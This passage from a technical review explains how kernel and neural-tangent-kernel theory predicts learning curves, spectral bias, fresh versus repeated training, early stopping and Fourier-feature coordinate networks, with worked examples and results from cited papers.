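where the μⱼ are now the eigenvalues of the n × n kernel matrix of the training set. With a ridge δ, kernel regression leaves a fraction δ/(μⱼ + δ) of the labels' component along eigenvector j unfitted. The denominator is thus the square of the average unfitted fraction. If that fraction is 0.1 and the training loss is 0.002, the estimated test loss is 0.2. A model that could have fitted almost anything gets little credit for a small training loss.

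Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle-physics dataset. The estimator closely followed the loss on 1,000 other examples for three kernels and a range of widths and ridges. With only 200 images, it still identified the kernel width and ridge that gave the lowest test loss. Four-fold cross-validation also identified them, but requires training repeatedly on parts of the data.

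Wei and colleagues ran a larger test on the empirical NTKs of residual networks, most of them already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the kernels for regression on new image datasets, without training the networks further. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, kernel regression misclassified 19.0% of the test images, compared with 15.9% when they trained the whole network on the task.

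More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true loss, in both absolute and relative terms. The next table shows how well the estimator and two simpler measures correlated with the true loss across training set sizes and ridges. The "eigenvalues only" measure assumes that the target's power in each mode is proportional to the eigenvalue, apart from noise. The "norm only" measure uses the size of the fitted coefficients, as many classical error bounds do.

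| Dataset and network | Estimator | Eigenvalues only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm gets the direction wrong. The fitted coefficients grow as the training set grows, while the test loss falls.

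The weakness of the eigenvalues-only measure is further evidence that alignment matters. Wei and colleagues also compared the kernels of a ResNet-34 before and after training on ImageNet, using CIFAR-100 as the task. They assumed that the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(−b) and the target's power in the i-th mode as i^(−a). Pretraining lowered b from 1.48 to 1.26, which flattened the spectrum and on its own would make learning harder. But it also raised a from 1.02 to 1.13, which moved more of the target's power into the leading modes. With n training examples, the measured loss fell as n^(−0.124) for the pretrained kernel and n^(−0.014) for the untrained one, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 8% and 1% respectively.

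Wei and colleagues prove that the estimator is accurate if the kernel matrix obeys a standard law of random matrix theory. Their error bound grows as the ridge shrinks, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained to convergence. The estimator also needs the training labels, and it predicts the loss only at the n for which we already have data. Predicting the rest of the learning curve requires the eigenvalues and target coefficients beyond that point.

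### Eigenfunctions from the principal components

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, by Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, replaces the diagonalization with an explicit formula. The formula requires a rotation-invariant kernel, such as the NTK of a fully connected network, and the covariance matrix of the images.

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the principal components, uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Let γᵢ be the variance along component i and zᵢ the coordinate along it, scaled to have variance 1. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. The first few are

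h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

If z has a standard normal distribution, the average of the product of any two different ones is zero. A list α = (α₁, …, α_d) gives the degree in each coordinate, and |α| is their sum. The approximate eigenfunctions and eigenvalues are

φ_α = ∏ᵢ h_αᵢ(zᵢ), λ_α = c_|α| ∏ᵢ γᵢ^αᵢ.

The level coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, … come from the kernel's power series for inputs of typical length,

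K(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x · x′) + c₂(x · x′)²/2 + c₃(x · x′)³/6 + …

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the data are Gaussian and each term of the series is much smaller than the one before. The constant term gives a constant eigenfunction with eigenvalue c₀. The next term is c₁ Σᵢ γᵢ zᵢ zᵢ′, so each zᵢ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue c₁γᵢ. The quadratic term contains c₂γ₁γ₂(z₁z₂)(z₁′z₂′), which gives z₁z₂ the eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂. It also contains ½c₂γ₁² z₁²(z₁′)². Since z₁² = √2 h₂(z₁) + 1, this equals c₂γ₁² h₂(z₁)h₂(z₁′) plus terms that involve the constant function. These extra terms hardly change the constant mode because it is so much larger, which leaves h₂(z₁) with eigenvalue c₂γ₁². Higher degrees work the same way.

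This example uses two-dimensional Gaussian data with variances γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.05, and the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) with σ² = 10. For this kernel c_ℓ is proportional to 1/σ^(2ℓ), so each factor of z₁ multiplies the eigenvalue by γ₁/σ² = 0.1 and each factor of z₂ multiplies it by γ₂/σ² = 0.005. This combination of data and kernel has an exact solution to compare with. The table gives the eigenvalues relative to that of the constant mode.

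| Eigenfunction | Approximate eigenvalue | Exact eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| z₂ | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| (z₁³ − 3z₁)/√6 | 0.001 | 0.00059 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.0005 | 0.00042 |

The approximation predicts the correct order, but its errors grow with the degree in z₁, from 19% for z₁ to about 70% for the cubic. With a wider kernel (σ² = 100), these two errors shrink to 2% and 6%.

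With σ² = 10, kernel regression learns a quadratic function of the first component before a linear function of the second. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, all the variances are equal, so every polynomial of the same degree has the same eigenvalue and the loss falls in steps. In photographs, the variances differ greatly, so the eigenvalues of polynomials of different degrees interleave and the steps blur. Karkada and colleagues found that a model with equal variances predicted learning curves for images poorly.

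### Learning curves for photographs

To predict a learning curve, Karkada and colleagues also need the target's coefficients. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly, and projecting the labels onto each one separately counts some of the power twice. To avoid this, they go through the polynomials in order of degree and subtract from each its overlap with the earlier ones. They do this with up to 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 images, and treat the label power that the polynomials don't capture as noise. The coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so they can measure them once and reuse them for many kernels.

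They tested the method on three datasets:

- CIFAR-5m, more than five million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10
- SVHN, more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits
- ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels.

The approximate eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched those from diagonalization for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m, a Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), on SVHN, and a ReLU network's NTK on ImageNet-32. The predicted learning curves also followed the measured ones, for single polynomials and for real labels such as whether an image shows a vehicle or an animal, or whether a digit is even or odd. For polynomials on ImageNet-32, the method correctly predicted the actual number of examples the Laplace kernel needs to reduce the loss to 0.5, as well as how this number grows with the polynomial's degree.

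For comparison, they diagonalized a kernel matrix of 25,000 images. The predictions from this matrix got worse as the number of training images, n, approached 25,000. This is unavoidable when the dataset is treated as the whole distribution, because a model without a ridge that has trained on all 25,000 images has zero error on them.

The Hermite method answers the objection only in part. The eigenvalues require no labels, but for a real task the coefficients require 80,000 labelled images. The evidence is also weaker for neural networks than for kernels in general. In the main experiments, the learning curves for real labels come from the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, while the NTK was tested on synthetic targets. The NTK runs used images that the researchers had partly whitened, which evens out the variances, and scaled to equal length. They also gave the biases three to four times the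 variance of the weights. (The paper also reports that trained networks learn the polynomials in the predicted order, a result that belongs with the case on moving kernels.)

### Conditions for the Hermite approximation

Karkada and colleagues identify three conditions and show that breaking any of them usually makes the approximation fail.

The derivation above requires the level coefficients to fall quickly enough that γ₁c_(ℓ+1) is much smaller than c_ℓ. Otherwise the terms of the series interfere with each other. The approximation failed on synthetic data with γ₁ ≈ 0.83 when the Gaussian kernel was narrowed to a width σ of about 1.

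For some kernels, the data must also vary in many directions. The power series describes the kernel only for inputs of one fixed length, and Gaussian vectors have nearly equal lengths only if their variance isn't concentrated in a few directions. The effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², measures this spread. It is about 1.1 in the two-dimensional example and about 9 for CIFAR-5m, although each image has 3,072 pixel values. The Laplace kernel needs an effective dimension of about 20, and the ReLU NTK is particularly sensitive to low values, which is why the images needed whitening. A Gaussian kernel, which is smooth where its two inputs coincide, works even in one dimension.

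Another problem is that the level coefficients of the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK grow so fast at high degree that the approximate eigenvalues eventually increase without limit. The researchers therefore stop the series, usually at a degree between 5 and 10, and add the omitted eigenvalues to the ridge.

The remaining condition is that the data be "Gaussian enough", which the paper does not define precisely. The distributions of the leading principal components are close to Gaussian for CIFAR-10, less so for SVHN, even less so for MNIST, and not at all for a table of mushroom characteristics. The approximation got worse in the same order, and for the mushrooms it captured only the rough trend. The method therefore works better on complex photographs than on simple digits.

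### Why non-Gaussian features often behave like Gaussian ones

The Hermite approximation thus works poorly on MNIST, while the test-loss formula works very well. The approximation assumes that the images are Gaussian, whereas the formula assumes that the values of the eigenfunctions are independent Gaussian draws. As on the circle, these values are not really independent, so the formula's frequent success still needs an explanation.

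The Gaussian model's predictions succeed partly because of the squared loss. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two targets for which the model makes the same predictions. One was a polynomial with random coefficients in 50 dimensions, and the other depended on a single direction in the input space. They fitted both targets with random features, a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. The predictions were correct for both targets when they used squared loss for training and testing. When they changed either loss, for example by counting misclassified test inputs, the predictions failed for the single-direction target.

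The fitted function is roughly a multiple of the target plus a remainder that behaves like Gaussian noise. A random quadratic polynomial in many variables is a sum of many small terms, so its values are also close to Gaussian, but the square of a single coordinate has a skewed distribution. In both cases, Gaussian features reproduce the averages and covariances, which are all that the mean squared error depends on, but the share of wrong classifications depends on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues correct the model by adding a few non-Gaussian features for the directions relevant to the target.

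*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a broader class of problems. With squared loss, a model's performance can match the Gaussian prediction even if its outputs on new inputs are not Gaussian. The image tests of the formula all measured squared error, so their success does not guarantee that the formula also predicts accuracy.

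Even with squared loss, the learned function depends on a random kernel matrix built from non-Gaussian features, and the formula is accurate only if the randomness in that matrix averages out. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) tests whether it does in one dimension, where a single number x determines the values of all the eigenfunctions. The paper compares 2,000 sine waves with 2,000 independent Gaussian features and with 2,000 independent random signs. For n between 100 and 1,000 and a range of ridges, all three gave the same curves for bias and variance. The constants can still be slightly wrong when there is no ridge, as with the straight-line fits on the circle.

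In some cases even the formula's predicted rate is wrong. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, constructed a task of classifying points on a line by the sign of x, where the density of the data falls to zero at the boundary as |x|^χ. They used a Laplace kernel without a ridge. If the kernel is wide, the learned function is correct everywhere except between the two training points closest to the boundary, which it joins by a straight line. With n training points, about 1/n of the data falls in this gap, so the test loss shrinks as 1/n for any χ. The eigenvalues and coefficients predict a faster decline, as n to the power −(1 + χ/(χ + 2)). For χ = 1 the predicted power is −4/3, so a thousand times more data should cut the loss by a factor of 10,000, but the loss falls by a factor of only 1,000.

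The averaging fails here because the loss depends on the positions of just two training points. These positions vary between training sets, and their relative variation does not shrink as n grows. A ridge makes the learned function depend on more points. Tomasini and colleagues find that, in d dimensions, the prediction holds for ridges well above n to the power −1/(d + χ) and fails for ridges well below it.

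Without a ridge, the formula predicts the correct exponent for this task only as the dimension goes to infinity. Images have many more directions of variation than a line, and many training images lie near the boundary between two classes. Both properties probably help explain why the formula works on images, but Tomasini and colleagues point out that its success there is still not well understood.

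## Image classifiers trained on fresh and on repeated data

The formula for test loss describes a network that has finished training on n examples, and the decay law describes how far training has progressed after time t. In practice, both the data and the training time are limited. To see which limit matters at a given point in training, we can train the same network twice, once repeatedly on a fixed set of images and once on new images at every step.

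Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared image classifiers trained on fresh and on repeated data. They created CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10, to have enough images for the fresh run. In the main experiment, described in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Sedghi and Nakkiran, 2021), one network made 100 passes through 50,000 images, and an identical one made a single pass through 5 million. Both took the same number of steps with the same optimizer, step sizes and batch size.

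The main measure was the soft-error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over test images. The two runs stayed close until the repeated run had fitted its fixed training set, defined as reaching a training error below 1%. This held for a residual network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, the two test soft-errors were often within 3% of each other at that point. After that point, the repeated run's test error levelled off while the fresh run kept improving.

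The gaps were larger when the training set was small and when training did not use data augmentation, which randomly alters the images on each pass. Nakkiran and colleagues found similar behaviour when classifying ImageNet photographs as dogs or birds. But they constructed a linear regression problem in which the two runs differ widely, so the agreement depends on the data and the model.

### A limit from time and a limit from data

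Simon and colleagues explain the agreement with the effective regularization κ. They rely on an earlier result that stopping gradient descent at time t gives nearly the same test loss as training to the end with a suitable ridge. If we average the loss over examples, that ridge is δ = n/t. Substituting it into the equation for κ and dividing by n gives

1 = (1/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + 1/(tκ).

Early in training the sum is small, so κ ≈ 1/t. The network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above 1/t, and more data would not help. Late in training the last term vanishes, κ settles at κ(n), its value without a ridge, and more training no longer helps. With unlimited data, κ equals 1/t throughout. The fresh and repeated runs therefore separate around t = 1/κ(n), when the threshold set by training time falls to the one set by the number of examples.

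With this ridge, the ratio of test loss to training loss, (nκ/δ)², becomes (tκ)², which is near 1 early on and very large late.

An example with eigenvalues λᵢ = 1/i², a noiseless target with power 1/i² in mode i, and n = 1,000 shows how sharp the change is. The sum over modes is close to π/(2√κ), so κ(n) = (π/(2n))² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the crossover comes at t ≈ 405,000. The "half-learned mode" in the table has an eigenvalue equal to κ. The loss before training is 1.64.

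| Time t | Half-learned mode, fresh | Half-learned mode, repeated | Test loss, fresh | Test loss, repeated | Training loss, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | 0.0079 | 0.0092 | 0.0067 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 247 | 0.0025 | 0.0039 | 0.0015 |
| 405,000 | 637 | 393 | 0.0012 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 613 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.000003 |

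The repeated run improves little after the crossover, as in the experiments. But the slowdown is gradual, and at the crossover the repeated run's test loss is already 2.3 times that of the fresh run. This gap looks negligible compared with the initial loss but large compared with the remaining error.

Flatter spectra, which are more typical of images, bring the two test losses closer together. With the exponents Wei and colleagues measured for a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 (b = 1.26 and a = 1.13), the same formulas give the repeated run a test loss only 22% above the fresh run's at the crossover, although the repeated run's training loss is 79% below its test loss. The gap is small because the target's power is spread over so many modes that doubling κ hardly changes the loss. The crossover time grows as n^1.26, so with ten times as many images the crossover comes 18 times later, after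 1.8 times as many passes through the data.

Simon and colleagues tested the theory with kernel regression on handwritten digits, using the NTK of a fully connected network and varying the ridge. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, and 1/κ(n) marked the crossover for each n. The errors of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss showed the same pattern. This comparison is only qualitative, because the network, the images and the loss all differ from those in the kernel experiment.

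### When the spectrum has gaps

The agreement is strongest for inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, where the eigenvalues come in widely separated groups. In *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) prove that when t lies well between dʲ and dʲ⁺¹, and n well between dˢ and dˢ⁺¹, the fresh run has learned the target's components up to degree j, and the repeated run up to the smaller of j and s. The repeated run's training loss matches the fresh run's loss while t is much smaller than n, and is close to zero once t is much larger.

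Suppose d = 400 and n = 8,000, which is d^1.5. The repeated run fits its training set at a time of order 8,000. The fresh run starts to learn degree 2 only at a time of order d² = 160,000, because there are no eigenvalues between those of degrees 1 and 2. Between these times, the repeated run has almost no training error, but its test loss equals that of the fresh run.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated this case with a quadratic target that had a quarter of its power in the constant, half in degree 1 and a quarter in degree 2. In theory, the test losses on fresh and repeated data both fall from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.25. The loss on repeated data stays there, while the loss on fresh data falls to zero. At d = 400 the steps were somewhat rounded but clearly visible. Stochastic gradient descent on a network with 400,000 fixed random hidden units and trainable output weights behaved similarly.

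The period of agreement after fitting disappears when n is close to an integer power of d, because the training set is then just large enough to learn part of the next group.

The same paper shows why slower training can lead to a lower test loss. If the target doesn't change when the coordinates of x shift cyclically, building that symmetry into the kernel makes the repeated run behave as if it had d times as many examples. The run then takes about d times longer to fit the training set but reaches a lower test loss. Adding all shifted copies of each example to the training set has the same effect, which helps explain why data augmentation narrows the gap between repeated and fresh training.

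### Noise from small batches

The calculations so far follow the average gradient, but the classifiers were trained on small random batches. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, calculate the expected test loss for fresh batches of m examples and a fixed kernel. If Rᵢ is the expected squared error in mode i and L the total over all modes, one step of size η changes Rᵢ to

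[(1 − ηλᵢ)² + η²λᵢ²/m] Rᵢ + (η²/m) λᵢ² L.

This is exact if the features are Gaussian. The last term couples the modes, because error in any one of them disturbs them all, most strongly those with high eigenvalues. For large batches or small steps, the coupling vanishes and each mode decays independently again. Without label noise, the disturbance shrinks with the loss. Label noise of variance ε² replaces L with L + ε² in the last term, so at a constant step size the loss stops falling about ηε² Σλᵢ/(2m) above the noise.

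For repeated passes over a fixed training set, Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory predicts that the training loss goes to zero while the test loss levels off at a value that depends on the size of the set. Experiments on MNIST with 4,000 random features matched this prediction. They also used their simpler theory for fresh data to predict how fast the test loss falls when networks 500 units wide train repeatedly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These predictions were accurate, which makes sense if the two kinds of training give matching results until the network has fitted the data.

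In this theory, a larger batch always lowers the expected loss after a given number of steps, though small batches can reach a lower loss for a fixed number of gradient evaluations. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Implicit Bias* from experiments with image and language data. When networks saw each example only once, small batches saved computation but did not lead to better solutions.

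### When early stopping helps

With a fixed training set and noisy labels, the test loss can rise again late in training. To see why, suppose that there are many more examples than relevant modes, so that each mode evolves almost independently. The noise is independent from one example to the next, so it has no preferred direction and adds an error of variance ε²/n to the coefficient of every mode. After time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λᵢt) of both the signal and the noise in mode i. The expected error in that mode is

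vᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt) + (ε²/n)(1 − exp(−λᵢt))².

The first term is missing signal and the second is fitted noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop for this mode alone,

tᵢ = (1/λᵢ) ln(1 + nvᵢ²/ε²).

For a mode without signal, this is zero. All modes share one stopping time, so early stopping works well if the signal lies in high-eigenvalue modes and the low-eigenvalue modes contain mostly noise. Early stopping discards signal if a low-eigenvalue mode has power well above ε²/n.

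For example, suppose a kernel has one mode with eigenvalue 1 and 50 modes with eigenvalue 0.01, with n = 1,000 and ε² = 10. The noise contributes up to 0.01 per mode. The table gives the error for a target with unit power in the fast mode only, and for a target that also has unit power in one slow mode.

| Stopping time | Signal in fast mode only | Signal also in a slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
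| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 110 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Never | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Stopping training at time 4.6 is nearly ideal for the target in the fast mode, but for the target in the slow mode it is worse than not stopping at all. The best stopping time for the slow target is about 110, when the network has fitted two thirds of both the signal and the noise in that mode.

In the power-law case with 1,000 examples, adding label noise of variance 0.01 makes the error against clean labels fall to about 0.006 near t = 100,000 and then rise to 0.012, so stopping at the minimum halves the error. Early stopping barely helps on the sphere, because fitting the noise there hardly raises the test loss. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues also includes label noise, and the test loss of the run on repeated data still stays flat after the model has fitted that data.

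### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

The deep bootstrap experiments compare errors but do not show which functions a classifier learns first. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured this for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. It extended the method of Rahaman and colleagues, who had added a wave to the labels of two classes of digits. For each image, part of the label's probability was moved from the correct class and spread equally over all ten classes. The amount moved varied sinusoidally with the image's norm (its length as a vector).

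The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest frequencies within 250 passes. Wider networks fitted a wave of a given frequency more easily.

Their other method, which leaves the labels unchanged, gradually blends one test image into another, records the predicted class probabilities at 50 to 100 points along the way, and takes their Fourier transform. As training went on, the share of high frequencies rose on paths between images of different classes but fell on paths between images of the same class. More accurate networks showed a larger difference between the two kinds of path, whether the improvement came from more data, better augmentation or a better architecture.

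The fall in within-class frequency is consistent with spectral bias. Correct labels are constant within a class and jump at its boundary, like a square wave. Adding higher harmonics to a sine wave turns it into a square wave by making the jumps steeper and the stretches between them flatter. A single frequency for the whole function cannot show both changes. On ImageNet, the within-class frequency fell during training for residual networks but rose for some other architectures. In a 50-layer residual network, it was higher for classes with more varied images.

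A function has high frequency if its output changes quickly as the image changes, whereas an image has high frequency if its brightness changes quickly from pixel to pixel. A classifier that responds linearly to fine texture is therefore a low-frequency function, even though it uses high image frequencies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses "spectral bias" to mean accuracy on images from which a filter has removed some frequencies, so its results neither confirm nor contradict those of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues. The same is true of the earlier findings reviewed in *Beyond Compression* (2026), that image classifiers often rely on texture and can be sensitive to high-frequency patterns.

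The two kinds of frequency interact. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made the label noise vary along particular image patterns, the networks fitted it most easily along patterns of low but nonzero image frequency. Natural images vary most along such patterns, which would give functions that vary along them larger eigenvalues. This could explain the preference, but the researchers could not rule out that the convolutional architecture causes it.

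### What cross-entropy changes

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Even if the kernel stays fixed, the formulas for κ and test loss no longer apply. With two classes, let p be the list of predicted probabilities and y the labels, each 0 or 1. The outputs then obey du/dt = −K(p − y), and the residual p − y obeys

d(p − y)/dt = −DK(p − y),

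where D is a diagonal matrix with entries pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). An example contributes 0.25 to D while the network is undecided and about 0.01 once it is 99% sure. The rates therefore change during training, by different amounts for different examples, which is why the modes interact.

Training also has no natural end, because a network that can classify every training example correctly can always lower the loss further by making its outputs larger. It therefore does not converge to the kernel regression solution. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a classifier may keep improving after it has classified the whole training set correctly, whereas their run on repeated data stops improving once it has fitted the data.

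The choice of test measure also matters more. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the two runs had similar soft-errors, but their cross-entropy test losses diverged. If the probability assigned to the correct class of a misclassified image falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the image's cross-entropy doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but its soft-error rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999. A network that becomes overconfident on repeated data can therefore have a much higher test loss with nearly the same error rate.

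In the label-noise experiments, the order of learning stays the same when the loss function changes, and fresh and repeated training still agree when we measure them by soft-error. The numerical predictions for the crossover time and the final test loss do not apply after this change. We also cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of a changing kernel in these experiments, because the classifiers were not trained in the lazy regime.

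## Networks that fit coordinates and solve differential equations

A coordinate network takes the position of a single pixel, rather than a whole image, and returns that pixel's colour, so a network trained on one image becomes a compressed copy of it. Coordinate networks can also represent solid objects. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict whether a point in space lies inside a statue. The weights took up 2 megabytes, compared with 7 to 79 for the original files.

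When a network learns to reproduce an image by mapping each pixel's position to its colour, spectral bias blurs the copy. The colour changes within a few pixels at a sharp edge, so fine detail is a high-frequency function of position. The frequencies in the image are therefore also the frequencies of the learned function, which is not the case for a classifier. On an ordinary sphere, which is two-dimensional like an image, the time needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k³. If the same law holds roughly for images, a wave with 100 oscillations across the picture takes a million times as long to learn as a wave with one, and training stops long before then.

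A plain network's kernel also depends on where the inputs lie in the picture, because it is a function of their lengths and inner product. Tancik and colleagues' networks could fit a bell curve centred at zero but fit the same curve poorly when it was moved sideways.

### Fourier features

Both problems have a simple remedy. Before the position v enters the network, we replace it with a list of waves,

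γ(v) = [cos(2πb₁·v), sin(2πb₁·v), …, cos(2πbₘ·v), sin(2πbₘ·v)],

where the frequency vectors bⱼ are random but fixed. Since cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β, the inner product of two mapped positions is

γ(v) · γ(v′) = Σⱼ cos(2πbⱼ·(v − v′)).

The inner product of two mapped positions depends only on the difference v − v′. Because all mapped positions have the same length, the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on this inner product, so the combined kernel is shift-invariant. If the points are evenly spaced on a periodic domain, its eigenfunctions are waves, as on the circle.

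The spread of the random frequencies sets the width of the kernel. If each component of bⱼ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of the cosines is

exp(−2π²σ²‖v − v′‖²),

a bell curve of width 1/(2πσ). Take an image 512 pixels wide. For σ = 1 the width is 81 pixels, for σ = 10 it is 8 pixels, and for σ = 100 it is 0.8 pixels. A narrow kernel has a wide spectrum, so a larger σ raises the eigenvalues of fast waves relative to those of slow ones. The network then spreads each frequency over its neighbours, because its kernel contains powers of the inner product, and multiplying cosines produces sums and differences of their frequencies. Tancik and colleagues found that deeper networks spread the frequencies more and need fewer of them.

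They trained on a quarter of the pixels in each 256 × 256 image and tested on another quarter. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. "Positional encoding" uses regularly chosen frequencies along only the horizontal and vertical axes.

| Input to the network | Photographs | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
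| Plain coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One frequency per axis | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Positional encoding | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Random Fourier features | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random features cut the squared error by a factor of about 4 for photographs and 16 for images of text. The best scale was σ = 10 for photographs and 14 for text, which has more sharp edges. Positional encoding did worse on diagonal waves, which its frequencies do not include.

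### The cost of too wide a spectrum

Learning high frequencies faster does not always lower the test error. On a grid with 256 points per side, a wave with 100 oscillations has the same values as one with 156, just as cos θ and cos 3θ agree at four points on a circle. Kernel regression divides the signal between the two waves in proportion to their eigenvalues. With σ = 10, almost all of it goes to the 100-oscillation wave. With σ = 100, about a third goes to the 156-oscillation wave, based on the formula for the mapping alone. The output is then correct at all the training pixels but has spurious detail between them that looks like noise.

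Tancik and colleagues found that small scales gave oversmoothed images and large scales gave noisy ones. In a one-dimensional experiment, they trained wide networks on 32 points of a random signal and gave the wave of frequency j the amplitude 1/jᵖ in the input map. Training loss fell faster with smaller p, but test loss was lowest at p = 1. The fixed-kernel model predicted both loss curves accurately. In another test with 1,024 training points, 16 random frequencies did as well as a dense set, and their standard deviation mattered far more than the shape of their distribution.

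Gradient descent does not find the right scale by itself. When the researchers trained the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies hardly moved and the results did not improve, so they chose σ by testing several values on held-out images. They could use the kernel formula to choose the amplitudes in small one-dimensional problems, but in two or three dimensions a dense set of frequencies needs too much memory. The formula also does not hold for Adam, which they used to train the image networks.

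Normalization can also even out the spectrum. In a simplified kernel matrix for T training points, every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is c. The constant function has the eigenvalue 1 + (T − 1)c, and all other modes have 1 − c. For T = 1,000 and c = 0.9, these are about 900 and 0.1. The constant mode limits the step size, and all the others learn about 9,000 times more slowly. Subtracting the average over the training points, as batch normalization does inside the network, removes this common component. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* that batch and layer normalization greatly reduce the largest eigenvalue and the variance of the eigenvalues but hardly change their mean. They also report sharper images. Their method also helps networks with Fourier features, which otherwise learn well only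 the frequencies close to those in the input map.

### Training on an equation instead of values

In medical imaging, the training data are often not the image itself. A magnetic resonance scanner measures some of its Fourier coefficients, for instance. If a matrix A turns the network's outputs u into measurements, the loss is ½‖A(u − y)‖² and the outputs obey

du/dt = −KAᵀA(u − y).

When a network is trained on scanner measurements, the eigenvalues of KAᵀA set the learning rates, where K is the kernel matrix and A maps the image to the measurements. The training error doesn't depend on frequencies the scanner never measures, so the kernel alone determines what the network fills in there. When Tancik and colleagues tested this with about 13% of the coefficients, random Fourier features raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 26.1 to 34.5 decibels.

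A physics-informed network goes further and needs no measured values inside the domain. Its output u(x) is a candidate solution of a differential equation, and its loss measures how badly u violates the equation and the boundary conditions. For the one-dimensional Poisson equation u″ = f with boundary values g, the loss is

L = ½ Σ (u(x_b) − g(x_b))² + ½ Σ (u″(x_r) − f(x_r))²,

with boundary points x_b and interior points x_r. Wang, Yu and Perdikaris (2020), in *When and why PINNs fail to train*, derived the kernel for this loss. It has a block K_uu for the boundary values, a block K_rr for the equation and two blocks that couple them:

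d/dt [u(x_b), u″(x_r)] = −[K_uu K_ur; K_ru K_rr] [u(x_b) − g, u″(x_r) − f].

The block K_rr contains the gradients of u″ with respect to the parameters, and K_uu contains the gradients of u. Wang and colleagues proved that, for this equation, the whole kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinite width if the network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, and its parameters remain bounded.

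The two diagonal blocks can differ greatly in size. Differentiating sin kx twice gives −k² sin kx, so if waves are eigenfunctions, the equation term multiplies their eigenvalues by k⁴. Spectral bias remains with a smooth activation such as tanh, because the kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. But the factor of k⁴ can make the equation term train much faster than the boundary term. The network then quickly finds a function with u″ = f, which may differ from the true solution by any straight line A + Bx, because a straight line's second derivative is zero. Only the boundary term can correct this error, and it trains slowly.

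Wang and colleagues compare the blocks by their traces. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of points gives an average rate of learning. They multiply the boundary loss by Tr(K)/Tr(K_uu) and the equation loss by Tr(K)/Tr(K_rr). If Tr(K_uu) is 100 and Tr(K_rr) is 10,000, the weights are 101 and 1.01, and both weighted traces become 10,100.

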